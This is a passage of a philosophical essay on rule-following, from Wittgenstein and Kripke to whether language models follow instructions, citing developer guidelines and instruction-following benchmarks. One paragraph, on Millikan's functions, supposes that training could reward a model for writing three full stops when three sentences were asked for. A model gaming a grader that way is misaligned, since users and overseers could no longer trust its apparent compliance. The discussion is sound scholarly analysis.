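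Pointing, even inwardly, doesn't establish how to use a word. In an example Law takes from Wittgenstein, someone points at a pencil and says "tove", which could mean pencil, yellow, wooden, or weighing less than 500 grams. If the diarist explains that "S" stands for a sensation, he is borrowing the word "sensation" from the language he shares with everyone else (§261). In §265 Wittgenstein imagines someone who checks the time of a train by picturing a page of the timetable. The picture can confirm the time only if there is a real timetable that it might match. Wittgenstein compares checking without one to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

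Law objects that public language can't have begun with pointing and naming either. It must have begun in some other way, and he asks why the diarist couldn't begin that way too. The signalling models offer a possible answer. Their senders and receivers never define a sign, but they adjust what they do according to results, such as whether a slab arrived when the wall needed one. The diarist has no such results to adjust to, because nothing goes wrong if he writes "S" on the wrong day.

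In §270, Wittgenstein supplies the missing consequence. The diarist discovers that his blood pressure rises whenever he has the sensation, so he can use "S" to report a rise without an instrument. "S" now has a use, and he can get it wrong. But the sign is no longer private, because anyone with an instrument can check whether "S" is correct, and it makes no difference whether he has recognised the same inner sensation each time.

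This makes the no-standard reading much stronger than the memory reading, though it isn't a proof. A follower of David Lewis could say that some sensations really are alike, and that "S" applies to the most natural kind that Monday's sensation belonged to. The diarist could then be wrong without anyone ever finding out. Ruling this out requires denying that likeness alone can give a sign a meaning.

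### Crediting Jones with addition

Kripke argues more directly that there is no private language. He accepts his sceptic's claim that no fact about a person considered in isolation makes "plus" mean addition, and asks instead when other people may say that someone means addition. They may say it of Jones if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if his wrong answers look like slips in a procedure they recognise. Smith, who forgets to carry, would probably meet this standard because others can show him where he went wrong, but someone who often gave answers like "5" for 68 + 57 would not.

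The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such judgements help someone who wants to buy five apples and needs a grocer who counts as she does. Kripke compares his solution with David Hume's account of causes, in which one event causes another only as part of a regular pattern of similar pairs. Similarly, for Kripke, it makes sense to say that Jones means addition only when we consider him as a member of a group whose answers mostly agree. In the diarist's case there is nothing for anyone to compare, so nobody is entitled to say that he means anything by "S".

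This solution's test, "Credit people with addition only when their answers agree with yours", is itself a rule. The sceptic can ask what makes it true that the customer is following that rule, and not a variant that lets her trust any grocer after next March. If there are no facts about which rules people follow, there is no fact about this one either. Boghossian and others have therefore called the solution incoherent.

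George Wilson tries to rescue it by arguing that the sceptic has refuted only one picture of meaning, in which a speaker first singles out a property in thought and then attaches a word to it. Facts about meaning could still exist, but they would be settled over time as people used the word. Alexander Miller replies that the sceptic can challenge this second picture too. This seems right, since a whole community has also done only finitely many sums.

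### When everybody is wrong

Suppose every shopkeeper in a town learnt multiplication from a table with a misprint, 7 × 8 = 54. A child who says "56" disagrees with all of them and is right. If the correct answer were the one most people give, she would be wrong.

In §240 Wittgenstein observes that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule. In §241 an imagined critic accuses him of saying that human agreement decides what is true and false. Wittgenstein replies that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement in "form of life", not in opinions. In §242 he adds that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions. What we call measuring, for example, depends partly on getting fairly constant results. If surveyors never agreed on the length of any wall, however carefully they worked, it would be odd to call what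 they did measuring.

Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, takes an example from Wittgenstein's lectures, in which people multiply numbers with a thousand digits. After a certain point their results differ, even after checking. Wittgenstein concluded that this is no longer a calculation. So multiplication requires agreement, but consulting other people isn't a step in multiplying. Malcolm says that a driver at a signpost doesn't ask other motorists which way it points. But if drivers generally disagreed about which way signposts pointed, signposts would be useless.

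This deals with the misprint, because the townspeople still agree in how they count, and any of them who lays out seven rows of eight eggs will count 56. They can therefore use their shared practice of counting to correct their shared opinion.

The answer is less clear if everyone, after every kind of check, continues "+2" with 1004. Wright (1984) argues that if we want meaning to settle which uses are correct whatever anybody goes on to think, the community fares no better than the private linguist. Whatever seems right to everyone would be right, just as whatever seemed right to the diarist was right. Wright is willing to accept a thinner notion of correctness, but Baker and Hacker are not, because they hold that the rule alone determines what is correct. Malcolm objects that people have to work out how a rule applies, that equally intelligent people with the same training could reach different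 results, and that if they often did, nobody would know what a rule was.

Neither side thinks the number of people matters much in itself. Simon Blackburn argued that the members of a community relate to one another much as the successive moments of one person's life do. If the diarist's agreement on Tuesday with what he did on Monday doesn't supply a standard, it is hard to see why agreement with a neighbour should. The townspeople can correct their table because they have eggs to count, which one person could do alone.

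### Two Crusoes

Defoe's Robinson Crusoe grew up in England before his shipwreck, and nobody denies that he could count his goats. In *Man as the Measure*, Pears asks whether Crusoe's use of words might have drifted during his years alone without his noticing. A companion might have noticed, though the way companions use words can also drift in the same direction.

The dispute is about whether a Crusoe isolated from birth could follow rules. Baker and Hacker think he could, and Blackburn and Colin McGinn also reject the idea that a rule needs an actual community. For Baker and Hacker, a practice need not be shared but must be sharable, meaning that another person could learn the technique and tell correct uses from incorrect ones. They read §199 as requiring many occasions of obeying a rule, not many people. They also appeal to the people in §243 who speak only in monologue, whose language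 an explorer might translate.

Malcolm replies that these people might have learnt to speak in the ordinary way and then joined a monastic order that forbids conversation. He suspects Baker and Hacker of relying on "What sometimes happens might always happen", the principle Wittgenstein attacks in §345. He also points out that Wittgenstein says "language" and "rule", not "shared language" and "shared rule", when describing what would be lost without agreement.

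Malcolm finds further support in Wittgenstein's notes on mathematics. A caveman who draws a regular pattern on his wall is not following a rule, nor is a thrush that keeps repeating a phrase. If one chimpanzee scratches a figure in the earth and another scratches a row of them, they are following a rule only if there is also instruction, imitation, failed attempts, reward and punishment. Malcolm thinks that someone who has always been alone, and so has had none of this, could no more follow a rule than carry on a trade.

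The caveman and the thrush show that regularity isn't enough for rule-following, which Baker and Hacker can accept because they also require a standard. The chimpanzees show that teaching and correction can make behaviour count as rule-following, but not that they are necessary. Suppose a woman, alone on an island since birth, scratches a cross on any tree whose fruit has made her ill. One hungry winter she eats from a crossed tree and stays well. She scrapes off the cross, then goes to test the other trees she marked that week. She treats the cross as a mistake, and it is one because of the fruit, not because of how the matter seems to her. A second islander could help her find such mistakes, but he isn't needed for them to be mistakes.

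Malcolm could say that we call this a rule only by analogy with our own. Wittgenstein suggests this in the notes, where he says he can give himself a rule, but asks whether it is a rule only because it is like what people call a rule in their dealings with one another. But the woman's behaviour can be like ours even if she has never met any of us. Kripke similarly allows us to say that Crusoe follows rules, but he thinks that when we do, we are taking Crusoe into our community and applying our tests to him.

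John Canfield has tried to reconcile the two sides by comparing language to chess. Chess is essentially a game for two, yet a person can play against himself, as long as nobody takes such games as the model of chess. Language could likewise be essentially social and still allow a lifelong Crusoe as a marginal case. This fits most of what Wittgenstein wrote, but Canfield concedes the main point to Baker and Hacker, since a marginal rule-follower still follows rules.

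### Orders to oneself

Wittgenstein begins §243 by saying that a human being can give himself orders, obey them, and blame and punish himself. Suppose a woman writes herself a note, "Get up at six," then reads it at six and goes back to sleep. It seems fair to say that she disobeyed if she is annoyed with herself at nine, but if she had decided that she needed the rest, she withdrew the order.

A woman who orders herself to get up early can always withdraw the order, so her authority over herself looks weak. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that someone who is bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself. Wittgenstein asks in §268 of the *Philosophical Investigations* why his right hand can't give his left hand money. One hand can put coins in the other and even write a deed of gift, but the practical consequences of a gift don't follow. An order to oneself is less empty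 than such a gift, because the woman's wish to get up early conflicts with her wish to sleep.

She can obey or disobey only if what she ordered doesn't change with her later impression of it. Six is still written on the card when she would like it to be nine. She must also be able to fail and to count it as a failure. The diarist can't meet these conditions if he orders himself to call up the sensation S at noon. He can refuse to try, but if he tries he can't fail, because anything that seems to him to be S counts as S.

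The woman on the island meets the conditions for following a rule, but it is doubtful whether she gives herself orders. Her cross could mean "This fruit is poisonous" or "Don't eat this", and nothing in her life distinguishes the two. Giving orders may therefore require other people more than following rules does, because an order usually depends on one person's standing to tell another what to do.

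### What a rule-follower would need

The views make different demands on anyone who might be following a rule:

| View | What a rule-follower needs | The woman on the island |
|---|---|---|
| No-standard reading of §258 | Something other than its present impression that can make a use wrong | Passes |
| Kripke | Answers that agree with a community's in enough cases, and mistakes that others can recognise and correct | Passes if we apply our tests to her, but not considered alone |
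| Malcolm | A place in a way of acting that people share, teach and correct | Fails |
| Baker and Hacker | A regular way of acting, with a standard that someone else could learn | Passes |

The demands also differ in how they apply to someone who has joined a community but was never taught by one. A stranger might walk into a village with an adult's habits of speech and calculation, acquired by some freak accident rather than from a teacher. His sums agree with the villagers', and he accepts their corrections. By Kripke's test, they can credit him with addition once they have seen enough of his answers. Baker and Hacker would want to know whether the villagers could learn his technique and tell when he had misapplied it. Malcolm's view is harder to apply, because he stresses both an upbringing among people who teach and correct, which the stranger never had, and taking part in what people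 do together, which the stranger has only just begun.

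## Philosophical arguments over whether an AI system can follow an instruction

A language model somewhat resembles the stranger who walks into a village with an adult's habits of speech, but the villagers can see that the stranger is human, and a model isn't. Wittgenstein wrote about machines several times, usually to make a point about people, and his remarks are a good place to start asking how much this difference matters.

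### Reading machines and accidental calculators

In §193 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein observes that people use a drawing of a machine to show how its parts move. Someone who has the drawing can work out each position of the parts, much as he can work out the twenty-fifth number in the series 1, 4, 9, 16. The crank in the drawing can't bend, and when people confuse the drawing with the machine, the machine seems to contain its future movements already.

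Like the drawing, a flow chart with the steps "count the sentences" and "stop at three" does not allow a fourth sentence. Programmers who write ordinary software often start from such a chart and can check the computer's behavior against it. The developer of a language model instead adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well, without drawing a chart. If a user says that the model has to stop at three sentences, that requirement comes from his instruction, and the network may do something else.

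Wittgenstein's reading machines (§§156–164) are living creatures. By "reading" he means turning print into speech, or dictation into writing, whether or not the reader understands it. In his example, an untrained pupil looks at a word and happens to make roughly the right sound. A bystander says that the pupil is reading, but the teacher calls it an accident. The pupil keeps getting words right, and eventually the teacher declares that he can read. Wittgenstein says it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil read first, because what changed was his behaviour. The question does make sense for a device like a pianola that turns marks into sounds, because it might have started reading when someone connected certain parts by wires.

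A language model is like the pupil in that it is trained, and it is not obvious when in training it first followed an instruction. But researchers can also examine its parts, as they could a pianola's. In §158 an objector says that if we knew more about the brain, we could see when training had set up "the reading connexion", and Wittgenstein asks what the objector actually knows about these things. That was a good reply in the 1940s, but it is weaker against researchers who can record and change any number in a network.

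In §149 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that anyone who explains an ability by a state of some apparatus ought to have two criteria for that state, one based on how the apparatus is built and the other on what it does. A researcher who finds a structure that is active whenever a model complies has both. But she can call it the instruction-following structure only if she could already tell from the model's behaviour when it was following instructions.

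One might say that someone reads when he derives what he says from the text. Wittgenstein's clearest example is a pupil who copies print into handwriting by looking up the cursive form of each letter in a table. A pupil who always looks one row too low, writing b for A and c for B, is still deriving his letters from the table. But if he moves down another row each time the same letter comes up, it becomes hard to say how this differs from writing letters at random. Wittgenstein compares the search for the essence of deriving to pulling the leaves off an artichoke to find the real artichoke. A model that writes four sentences when the user asks for three, and eight when he asks for seven, never complies, but it still derives the number from the instruction, like the pupil who looks one row too low.

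In his notes on the foundations of mathematics, Wittgenstein imagines a calculating machine that came into existence by accident and shows the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks over its keys. One might be inclined to deny that this machine calculates, although it is physically the same as one that does. Wittgenstein thought that signs belong to mathematics only if people also use them outside it, such as to count or build. He also remarked that Alan Turing's machines are "humans who calculate". Turing had arrived at his abstract machine by analysing what a clerk does with pencil and paper.

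None of this shows that machines can't follow rules. When someone objects in §360 that a machine cannot think, Wittgenstein replies that this isn't an empirical statement. He says that people call something thinking only if it is a human being or like one, though they also say it of dolls. A language model is very like a human being in its writing but not in everyday activities such as eating.

§385 suggests how to proceed when the likeness is partial. Wittgenstein imagines a tribe that calculates only in the head, and asks whether the concept of calculating in the head would have "lost its purpose" there, a phrase he also uses about orders in §345. Saying that someone follows an instruction serves partly to predict what he will do in new cases and partly to hold him to it. With a language model, saying this might still be useful for prediction but not for holding someone responsible. Much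 of the disagreement among philosophers is about which use matters more.

### Bees and clocks

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described a regress in the idea that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. The learner would first have to understand the rules, and for that he would already need a language. The regress doesn't arise if he merely conforms to the rules. But someone can conform to a rule by accident, without ever thinking of it, and people don't speak English by accident.

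Sellars described a kind of behaviour between obeying a rule and happening to conform to it, which he called pattern-governed. Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes Sellars's 1974 definition, under which pattern-governed behaviour fits a pattern because reinforcement has selected the tendency to behave that way and extinguished the tendency to behave otherwise. Nobody has to intend the pattern. For example, a honeybee returning from a clover field makes the wiggles of its dance because the dance helped earlier bees to survive, not because it consults a plan or happens to wiggle the right way by luck.

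This is a fairly exact description of a model trained with rewards. It also explains why both "it follows the rule" and "it just happens to match" sound wrong. If training rewarded three-sentence answers to requests for three sentences, the match is no coincidence, even if the model never uses a rule for handling such requests.

Sellars also distinguished rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. A clock ought to strike on the hour, but it can't act on this rule, so the clockmaker has to. Children ought to call red things "red", which gives their parents a reason to teach them. The children conform to this rule before they can understand it. Later they understand it, use it to correct themselves and teach it to others, which Sellars thought was necessary to become a mature speaker. A model that writes three sentences on request conforms to a rule at least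 as a good clock does. The dispute is over whether it also understands the rule, uses it to correct itself or teaches it to others, as the children later do.

### Conforming without being answerable

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only the people in a conversation with a model make commitments or hold anyone to them. He relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a practice in which people keep score of one another's commitments. Someone who tells a friend that the train leaves at six is committed to that claim. The friend can ask how she knows, blame her if he misses the train, and trust her less next time. When people talk with a model, Fenoglio argues, they alone decide whether an output is correct and are accountable for what happens if someone acts on it. The output counts as a move in the conversation only if someone takes it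 up. On his view, a user can judge that an answer is wrong, but the model hasn't made a mistake, because it never committed itself to anything.

Fenoglio holds that greater capability makes no difference to whether an AI system can follow a rule. The system would need a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction it, and where it bears the consequences. He calls this a positional criterion and says that no evidence about behaviour could satisfy it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a place. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, reaches a similar conclusion from Brandom's criticism of regularism, the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly.

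*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) also draws on Brandom, but uses his work to understand how language models work rather than to support scepticism. Brandom holds that the meaning of a sentence depends primarily on what follows from it and what it follows from, rather than on what it represents. Arai and Tsugawa think this view suits the architecture of language models. Their use of Brandom is compatible with the sceptics' use, since a system might reproduce the inferential connections between sentences without being answerable for any of them.

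Muhammad looked for the difference in an explanation by a Claude Sonnet model. He pressed the model to adopt morally loaded terms, then stipulated a finding that contradicted one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it didn't clearly take responsibility for withdrawing what it had said. This is a single case study, and many people also struggle to withdraw what they have said.

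Small children are an awkward case for Fenoglio. A two-year-old comes when her father says "Come here", and seems to do it because he said so, long before anyone could reasonably hold her to account. Fenoglio could reply that her parents treat her as if she were answerable, and that she gradually becomes so. But people could treat a model that way too, and they already correct models, retrain them and take away their access to files. Fenoglio would presumably say that a model doesn't bear the loss of access as a person bears the loss of a job. That is plausible, but it relies on a claim about what the machine is like, and his positional criterion was meant to make such claims unnecessary.

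His appeal to Kripke is also weaker than it looks. He says that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as continuing correctly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses the quus argument similarly to conclude that a model based only on finite past uses of words can't capture their meaning. But Kripke directed the argument at people, whose past uses are also finite. If people escape it because they belong to a community, then whether an AI system can escape it too depends on what belonging requires. A chatbot with millions of users who argue with it is hardly isolated.

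Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022) gives an early version of the argument that AI systems merely conform to instructions rather than follow them. Shanahan argued that someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. He warned against saying that such a model knows or believes things, but thought these words might suit systems that could check what they said against the world. Many agents now do something like this when they run the code they have written and fix it.

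Shanahan's later work is less restrictive. In 2023 he and two colleagues proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character. In 2025 he and Iulia Comşa argued that a model shows introspection in a minimal sense if it correctly infers the setting that controls how random its output is.

The idea that a chatbot is playing a role suggests that it obeys only as an actor does. An actor playing a butler brings tea because the script requires it, not because the actor playing the duke has any authority over him. But suppose the duke departed from the script and asked for coffee, and the butler brought him real coffee. It would then be harder to say what his service lacked, other than the belief that he was serving a duke.

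### One cause for the whole pattern

Shanahan's early argument contrasts statistics with knowledge, and many people similarly contrast statistics with rules. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) calls the second contrast far too generic to explain how well models do at mathematics. "Statistical" describes how a network is trained, and a network trained this way might learn to carry digits much as a schoolchild does, or it might learn a much cruder method.

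Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, draws on the philosopher Martin Davies to distinguish knowing a rule from merely conforming to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and retrieves it when needed. It conforms to the rule if its outputs match it. A program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat". Davies's tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and conformity. A system has it if a single internal structure is responsible for the whole pattern the rule describes.

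In Budding's example, a small network completes sentences about landmarks. It answers "Paris" both to "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and to "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of". If it has memorised each sentence separately, an experimenter can change one answer without changing the other. If both answers depend on one structure, which Davies calls a causal common factor, changing that structure will change both. This test is also a reply to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked how anyone could tell which of several rules guided a speaker if they all fitted his behaviour and he couldn't state any of them.

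Davies himself doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. He thought inputs that belong together must share a property that sends them to the same structure. In a network, the word "coffee" produces different activity in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no shared property. Budding replies that a model only needs to represent similar inputs in similar ways, which the layers that encode words do. Her evidence is an experiment on an early model, GPT-J, in which researchers edited one stored fact and the answers to paraphrased questions usually changed with it. She admits that the edits sometimes failed to carry over or changed unrelated answers, and that other researchers found editing elsewhere in the network worked about as well.

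That experiment concerned facts. The fact about the Eiffel Tower is somewhere in the network's numbers, but the instruction "exactly three sentences" is in the text the model is processing. This difference strengthens the case that the model follows instructions, because the model has the rule in front of it, like Wittgenstein's pupil with his table, and information from those words can reach every later step. The model would still have to know tacitly how to respond to such words. It would lack that knowledge if it had separate machinery for "three sentences", "3 sentences" and "a sentence, then two more", even if it did well on all three.

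Tacit knowledge clearly improves on mere conformity because it identifies what causes the behaviour, but it doesn't provide a standard of correctness. A single structure could produce all of a network's sums and still compute quus, or compute addition badly, like the calculator with a melted cog. Budding notes that philosophers dispute whether tacit knowledge should count as knowledge, since a speaker can have it without the concepts needed to state the rule.

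### Compliance on loan

If the standard isn't inside the machine, it may come from the people who use it. The right answer from the calculator whose cog melted would then depend on what people use it to do, and the accidental calculator wouldn't calculate until somebody found it and used it. Searle has long held a similar view about books, whose words get their meaning from the people who write and read them. On this view, a model really does comply with an instruction, but its compliance derives from the people who use it.

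Fenoglio comes close to this view when he says that people give standing to what a model produces. The view easily explains mistakes. Whether a model wrote too many sentences depends on what the user asked for, so nobody has to find a standard in the network.

Fenoglio says that an exchange among machines which no person takes up may have effects but has no communicative standing. That may be right for reports, which need an audience, but it is less convincing for instructions, which require a change in the world. Suppose a user tells an agent on Friday to delete all files older than a year, and the agent does so on Sunday night. By Monday morning the files are gone, whether or not anybody has looked. The user supplied the standard, and the agent met it without further help.

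Millikan's account of functions suggests that the standard needn't come from users. A trained model might have the purpose of complying because training kept whatever made it comply, and this purpose would be as much the model's own as a hoverfly's purpose is its own. But training keeps whatever scores well. If a grading program counts sentences by counting full stops and rewards answers that contain three, it is unclear whether the model's purpose is to write three sentences or three full stops.

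### Settling for a disposition

Perhaps a model can follow an instruction as long as it would comply if someone gave it one. This is the least demanding of the positions, and §157 of the *Philosophical Investigations* offers it some support, since Wittgenstein says that for the living reading machine, "reading" meant reacting to written signs in certain ways. The position also treats people and machines alike. A builder who hires an assistant watches him work for a morning, and doesn't examine his brain or ask whether he grasps the concept of a rule.

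The objections to dispositional accounts of meaning also apply to dispositional accounts of instruction-following, and the most serious is again the difficulty of explaining mistakes. A model may reliably lose count after forty sentences. If its dispositions alone determine which instruction it is following, it has perfectly followed a different instruction rather than made a mistake. A defender can avoid this result by letting the user's words set the standard and using the model's dispositions only to judge how well it meets that standard, but this relies partly on the view that a system's compliance derives from its users.

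The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length, then looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would have all the right dispositions within that length, but most people would say that it follows no instructions and that its programmers worked out the replies. The example shows why a record of good responses doesn't settle whether a model follows instructions for anyone who cares how it produces its answers, though someone interested in actual models might ignore it because no real computer could hold such a table.

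### Teachers and scoring programs

Wittgenstein's comparison of rules with orders in §206 rests on training, and in §208 a teacher influences a pupil through agreement, rejection and encouragement. Training an AI system by reward also works through something like approval. Both kinds of training should carry over to new cases, and Wittgenstein distinguishes teaching that "points beyond" its examples from teaching that applies only to them.

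Fenoglio objects that a model trained on people's preferences hasn't absorbed their reasons. The objection is odd from someone who draws on Wittgenstein, because the pupil in the *Investigations* also starts without reasons, and his teacher soon runs out of them. If acting without reasons disqualified a model from following instructions, it would also disqualify a child who has just learnt to count.

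Training a model differs from teaching a pupil in other ways. A pupil who hears "No" can take it as a correction, but a score usually isn't part of the text that a model processes. The training procedure uses the score to change the network, without addressing the model. The teacher in §143 also has choices that a scoring program lacks. If a pupil copies 0, 1, 2, 3 as 1, 0, 3, 2, the teacher can try to wean him off the habit, or accept it and present the usual way of copying as a variant of it.

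Models also learn in a different order from the children of Wittgenstein's builders. The builders train their children to act on calls, and the children have no other language in which to discuss them. A model has processed many descriptions of people giving, obeying and ignoring orders before anyone trains it to comply. This may explain why a model can discuss an instruction it fails to carry out, which would be strange in one of the builders' children.

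In the last stage of Sellars's story, the pupil becomes a teacher. Developers do something similar when they use models to grade other models' answers against written rules. But a grader produced by the same kind of training may also behave as the rules require without following them. It would be stronger evidence of rule-following if the grader applied the rules to its own answers without being prompted.

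Wu and Xiao think a teacher isn't necessary, since they count the code their agents developed under reward as a language-game. Fenoglio says that conventions among models are only stable patterns until people take them up. Baker and Hacker's condition is easier to meet, because a patient researcher could learn the agents' code and spot errors in it.

### Who is entitled to give instructions

Obeying an order doesn't always involve recognising authority. An armed robber's victims do what he says because he says it, even though they think he has no right to give them orders. A sheepdog lies down at its owner's whistle and ignores a stranger's, though it probably has no concept of rights. But the gun explains the victims' obedience, and an ordinary prompt contains no comparable threat. If a model does more than react to words in the form of a command, it is most likely responding in some way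 to who is giving the instruction.

Developers have written down how they want models to respond to instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, in versions published since 2025, assigns each instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then system messages, then instructions from businesses and programmers who build on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines that anyone can override come last. Text that a user quotes or that the model retrieves through a tool has no authority unless someone higher in this order grants it some.

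Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names Anthropic, operators and users as Claude's principals, meaning those whose instructions it should give weight to. Anthropic usually gets the most trust and users the least, but the constitution says this isn't a strict hierarchy. Operators can't override certain protections for users, and Claude may refuse a seriously unethical request from Anthropic. The constitution compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer. If an airline's chatbot has instructions not to discuss the weather, Claude should generally comply even without an explanation, as a new employee would, on the assumption that there is a legitimate reason.

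The airline's instruction is close to a command in Hobbes's sense, since the operator doesn't have to give a reason. But the employee presumes that a good reason exists, and the constitution gives Claude less room to presume this when an instruction looks more harmful. Anthropic therefore wants something between obedience and taking advice. OpenAI's ranking looks more like a chain of command, although its fixed rules also limit what anyone may order.

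Both documents describe how a model should behave, and a model could behave that way without recognising anyone's authority. Its input is labelled to show which text comes from the operator and which from the user, and the model could simply respond to the labels, as a lock responds to a key. A lock opens for anyone with the right key, but a guard who checks a pass treats it as evidence that its holder may enter, so he can suspect a forgery or notice that the pass is for another building. Anthropic asks Claude to act more like the guard when it tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Even a guard may never have wondered why the people who issue passes are entitled to issue them, but if obedience required that much reflection, few soldiers would count as obeying orders.

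### Five tests

The arguments suggest five tests for whether a system follows an instruction:

1. The instruction changes the behaviour.
2. The change survives new wordings and new cases.
3. An inner state that carries the instruction's content causes the behaviour.
4. The system treats departures from the instruction as errors.
5. The system acts because someone entitled to give the instruction gave it.

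These tests don't define rule-following. *Following according to a rule is FUNDAMENTAL to our language-game* defends the difference between following a rule and acting in accord with it, but denies that anyone can explain following a rule without circularity. The fourth test illustrates the problem, since treating something as an error already requires having a standard. The tests can still be useful, just as a doctor can use several tests for an illness that she couldn't define without mentioning illness.

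The positions require different tests:

| Position | 1. Changes behaviour | 2. Survives new cases | 3. Inner cause | 4. Treats departures as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to comply is enough | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Compliance is real but borrowed | Yes | As far as users rely on it | No | Users do this |
| Tacit knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models only conform | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, and others must be able to hold the system to account |

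The table omits the fifth test because none of these positions requires a system to pass it in order to follow an instruction. People follow recipes without supposing that the cook has authority over them. The test matters only for the further claim that a system obeys someone because that person has authority.

A model can pass the first test without complying, like the one that always writes one sentence too many. The second test excludes memorised responses, but no finite number of new cases can exclude every bent rule. For the third test, information about the instruction might be present in the model but have no effect on its behaviour, so researchers have to alter that information and see whether the behaviour changes as its content would suggest.

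The fourth test is the hardest to apply. A model that apologises when a user points out a fourth sentence may only be producing what usually follows a complaint. The evidence would be better if the model found and removed the extra sentence itself, left a correct answer alone when a user wrongly complained, and did both with instructions unlike those in its training. Even this wouldn't satisfy Fenoglio, who requires that others can hold the model to account. But evidence of this kind would be enough in the case of the woman on the island, who scraped her cross off the harmless tree when nobody was there to hold her to account.

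The fifth test requires an experimenter to give the same instruction with and without the entitlement and change nothing else. This is possible with people, because a captain who has just lost his command may still have his voice and uniform. It is harder with a model, since the marks in its input are often its only evidence of who is speaking. The most useful cases are probably those in which the mark doesn't match the entitlement, such as when a genuine operator asks for something the developer has ruled out, or when a user's instructions count for more because the operator has said so.

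## Behavioural experiments on instruction-following in language models

Researchers can test whether a language model is following an instruction by asking for something it would not have produced anyway. Most behavioural experiments on instruction-following use a version of this test. They hold part of a prompt fixed, change the rest, and count how often the output matches what the prompt asks for.

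Some early results were discouraging. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave models a few examples of a reasoning task, each with a prompt attached. The models learned about as fast with many irrelevant or misleading prompts as with good ones, which suggested that the meaning of the prompts hardly mattered. But the examples also showed the models what to do, so they may not have needed the prompts to learn the task.

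In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, John Hewitt and colleagues (2024) trained models on answers alone, without the requests that the answers belonged to, and the models still responded to instructions. Models trained only on requests for poems would also write a recipe when asked. A likely explanation, which Hewitt and colleagues favour, is that the models had already learned how answers relate to requests during pretraining and needed only a little further training to start answering. These experiments concern how models come to respond to instructions, while later experiments have tested how closely models follow them.

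### Asking for the wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave models the same questions under two conditions. In one, they told the models to choose the correct option in a multiple-choice question, identify the true sentiment of a text, or give the answer to a sum. In the other, they told the models to choose an incorrect option, give the opposite sentiment, or give twice the answer. Only the instruction changed, and the prompts included no examples to copy.

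They tested five sizes of one model family, Qwen3.5, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). To separate ignoring an instruction from failing at the task, they looked only at questions that a model had got right under the ordinary instruction. Their failure rate is the share of these questions on which the model gave the right answer again after the prompt had asked for something else. For three of their nine datasets, the rates were:

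| Parameters | Reading comprehension | School science | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 92% | 84% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 36% | 37% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 1% | 9% |

The smallest model behaved much like the deaf assistant. It usually identified correctly whether a reviewer liked a film, but it kept giving the same answer when instructed to give the opposite one. The largest model nearly always changed its answer. Since only the instruction had changed, this is good evidence that the instruction made the difference, which is the first of the five tests for following an instruction.

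The figures in the middle of the table are harder to interpret. A model choosing at random would repeat the right answer 25 per cent of the time when there were four options, and 50 per cent of the time when the options were "positive" and "negative". The 9-billion-parameter model has exactly these scores on two of the datasets. It may have been guessing, but each figure is an average over three wordings of the instruction, and models of this size were the most sensitive to wording, so it could also have obeyed one wording and ignored another.

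Farajidizaji and Raina say that the small models ignored the instruction, but the models may have been unable to follow it in the time allowed. The researchers switched off the models' option to reason before answering, and for the multiple-choice and sentiment questions they compared how probable each permitted answer was as the model's first word. To comply, a model had to work out the right answer and avoid it in a single step.

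The arithmetic results have a different weakness. A model that returns 7 when it should have doubled 12 hasn't complied, but this isn't counted as a failure because it didn't return 12. Some failure rates are also based on very few problems. The smallest model solved under 9 per cent of one set of 180, so its failure rate there depends on about sixteen problems. On the same set, the failure rate was about 5 per cent for the 9-billion-parameter model and about 18 per cent for the largest, so larger models don't always comply more often.

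### Unpractised constraints

Many users add constraints on the form of an answer, such as a word limit or a required keyword. IFEval, the best-known benchmark for such constraints, includes 25 kinds that a short program can check. By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored over 80 per cent on it.

Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had become good at those 25 constraints rather than at following constraints in general. Their benchmark, IFBench, consists of 300 prompts that add 58 new kinds of constraint to real requests people had made to chatbots. One constraint requires an answer to contain two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models when the benchmark appeared, scored below 50 per cent.

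These scores are now old and don't by themselves show that the models had learnt anything narrow. The researchers chose the new constraints partly because they were challenging, so a lower score may just mean a harder test. Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained a model on 29 further constraints plus 5 to 25 of the kinds from IFEval. Adding more of the IFEval kinds improved the model's score on IFEval but made less difference to its score on IFBench. If practice with some constraints taught a general habit of doing what the prompt says, it should have helped with both.

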